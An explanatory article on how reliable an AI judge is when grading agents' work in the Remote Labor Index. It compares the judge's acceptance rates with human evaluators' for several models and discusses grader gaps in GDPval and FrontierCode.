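An AI model that could judge work as experts do would remove most of the cost of having experts judge it. The Remote Labor Index describes one such model, an agent that opens the files in the appropriate software and decides whether a client would accept the work. The paper sets the agent's threshold so that its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matches that of human evaluators, then tests the agent on two newer models.

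| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. But it overstated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold. Even if it accepted every GPT-5.5 project people had accepted, about two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted were ones people had rejected.

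The judge's false-pass rate on the earlier models was at most about 3%, because it accepted only about 3% of their work. On GPT-5.5 it was at least 12%. So the judge became at least four times as likely to accept inadequate work, even though its makers had not changed it. Newer models may make mistakes that are harder to see, and the Center for AI Safety adds that judging this work requires skill with professional software, which is still one of agents' weakest skills. To expose GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, for instance, the judge would have had to open the 3D model and inspect its shape.

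The Center for AI Safety also cites OpenAI's results for GDPval, where an automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. This gap is much smaller, but even a few grading mistakes can raise the overall score considerably if they mostly favour the AI's work.

FrontierCode uses ordinary tests wherever it can and has AI models judge narrower questions, such as whether a patch follows a particular convention. These should be easier to judge than whether a client would accept a whole project. On that broader question, an AI judge seems good enough to show which of two agents is better if the difference is large. To learn how often an agent's work is acceptable, people would have to review a sample from each new model and use the results to correct the judge's score.
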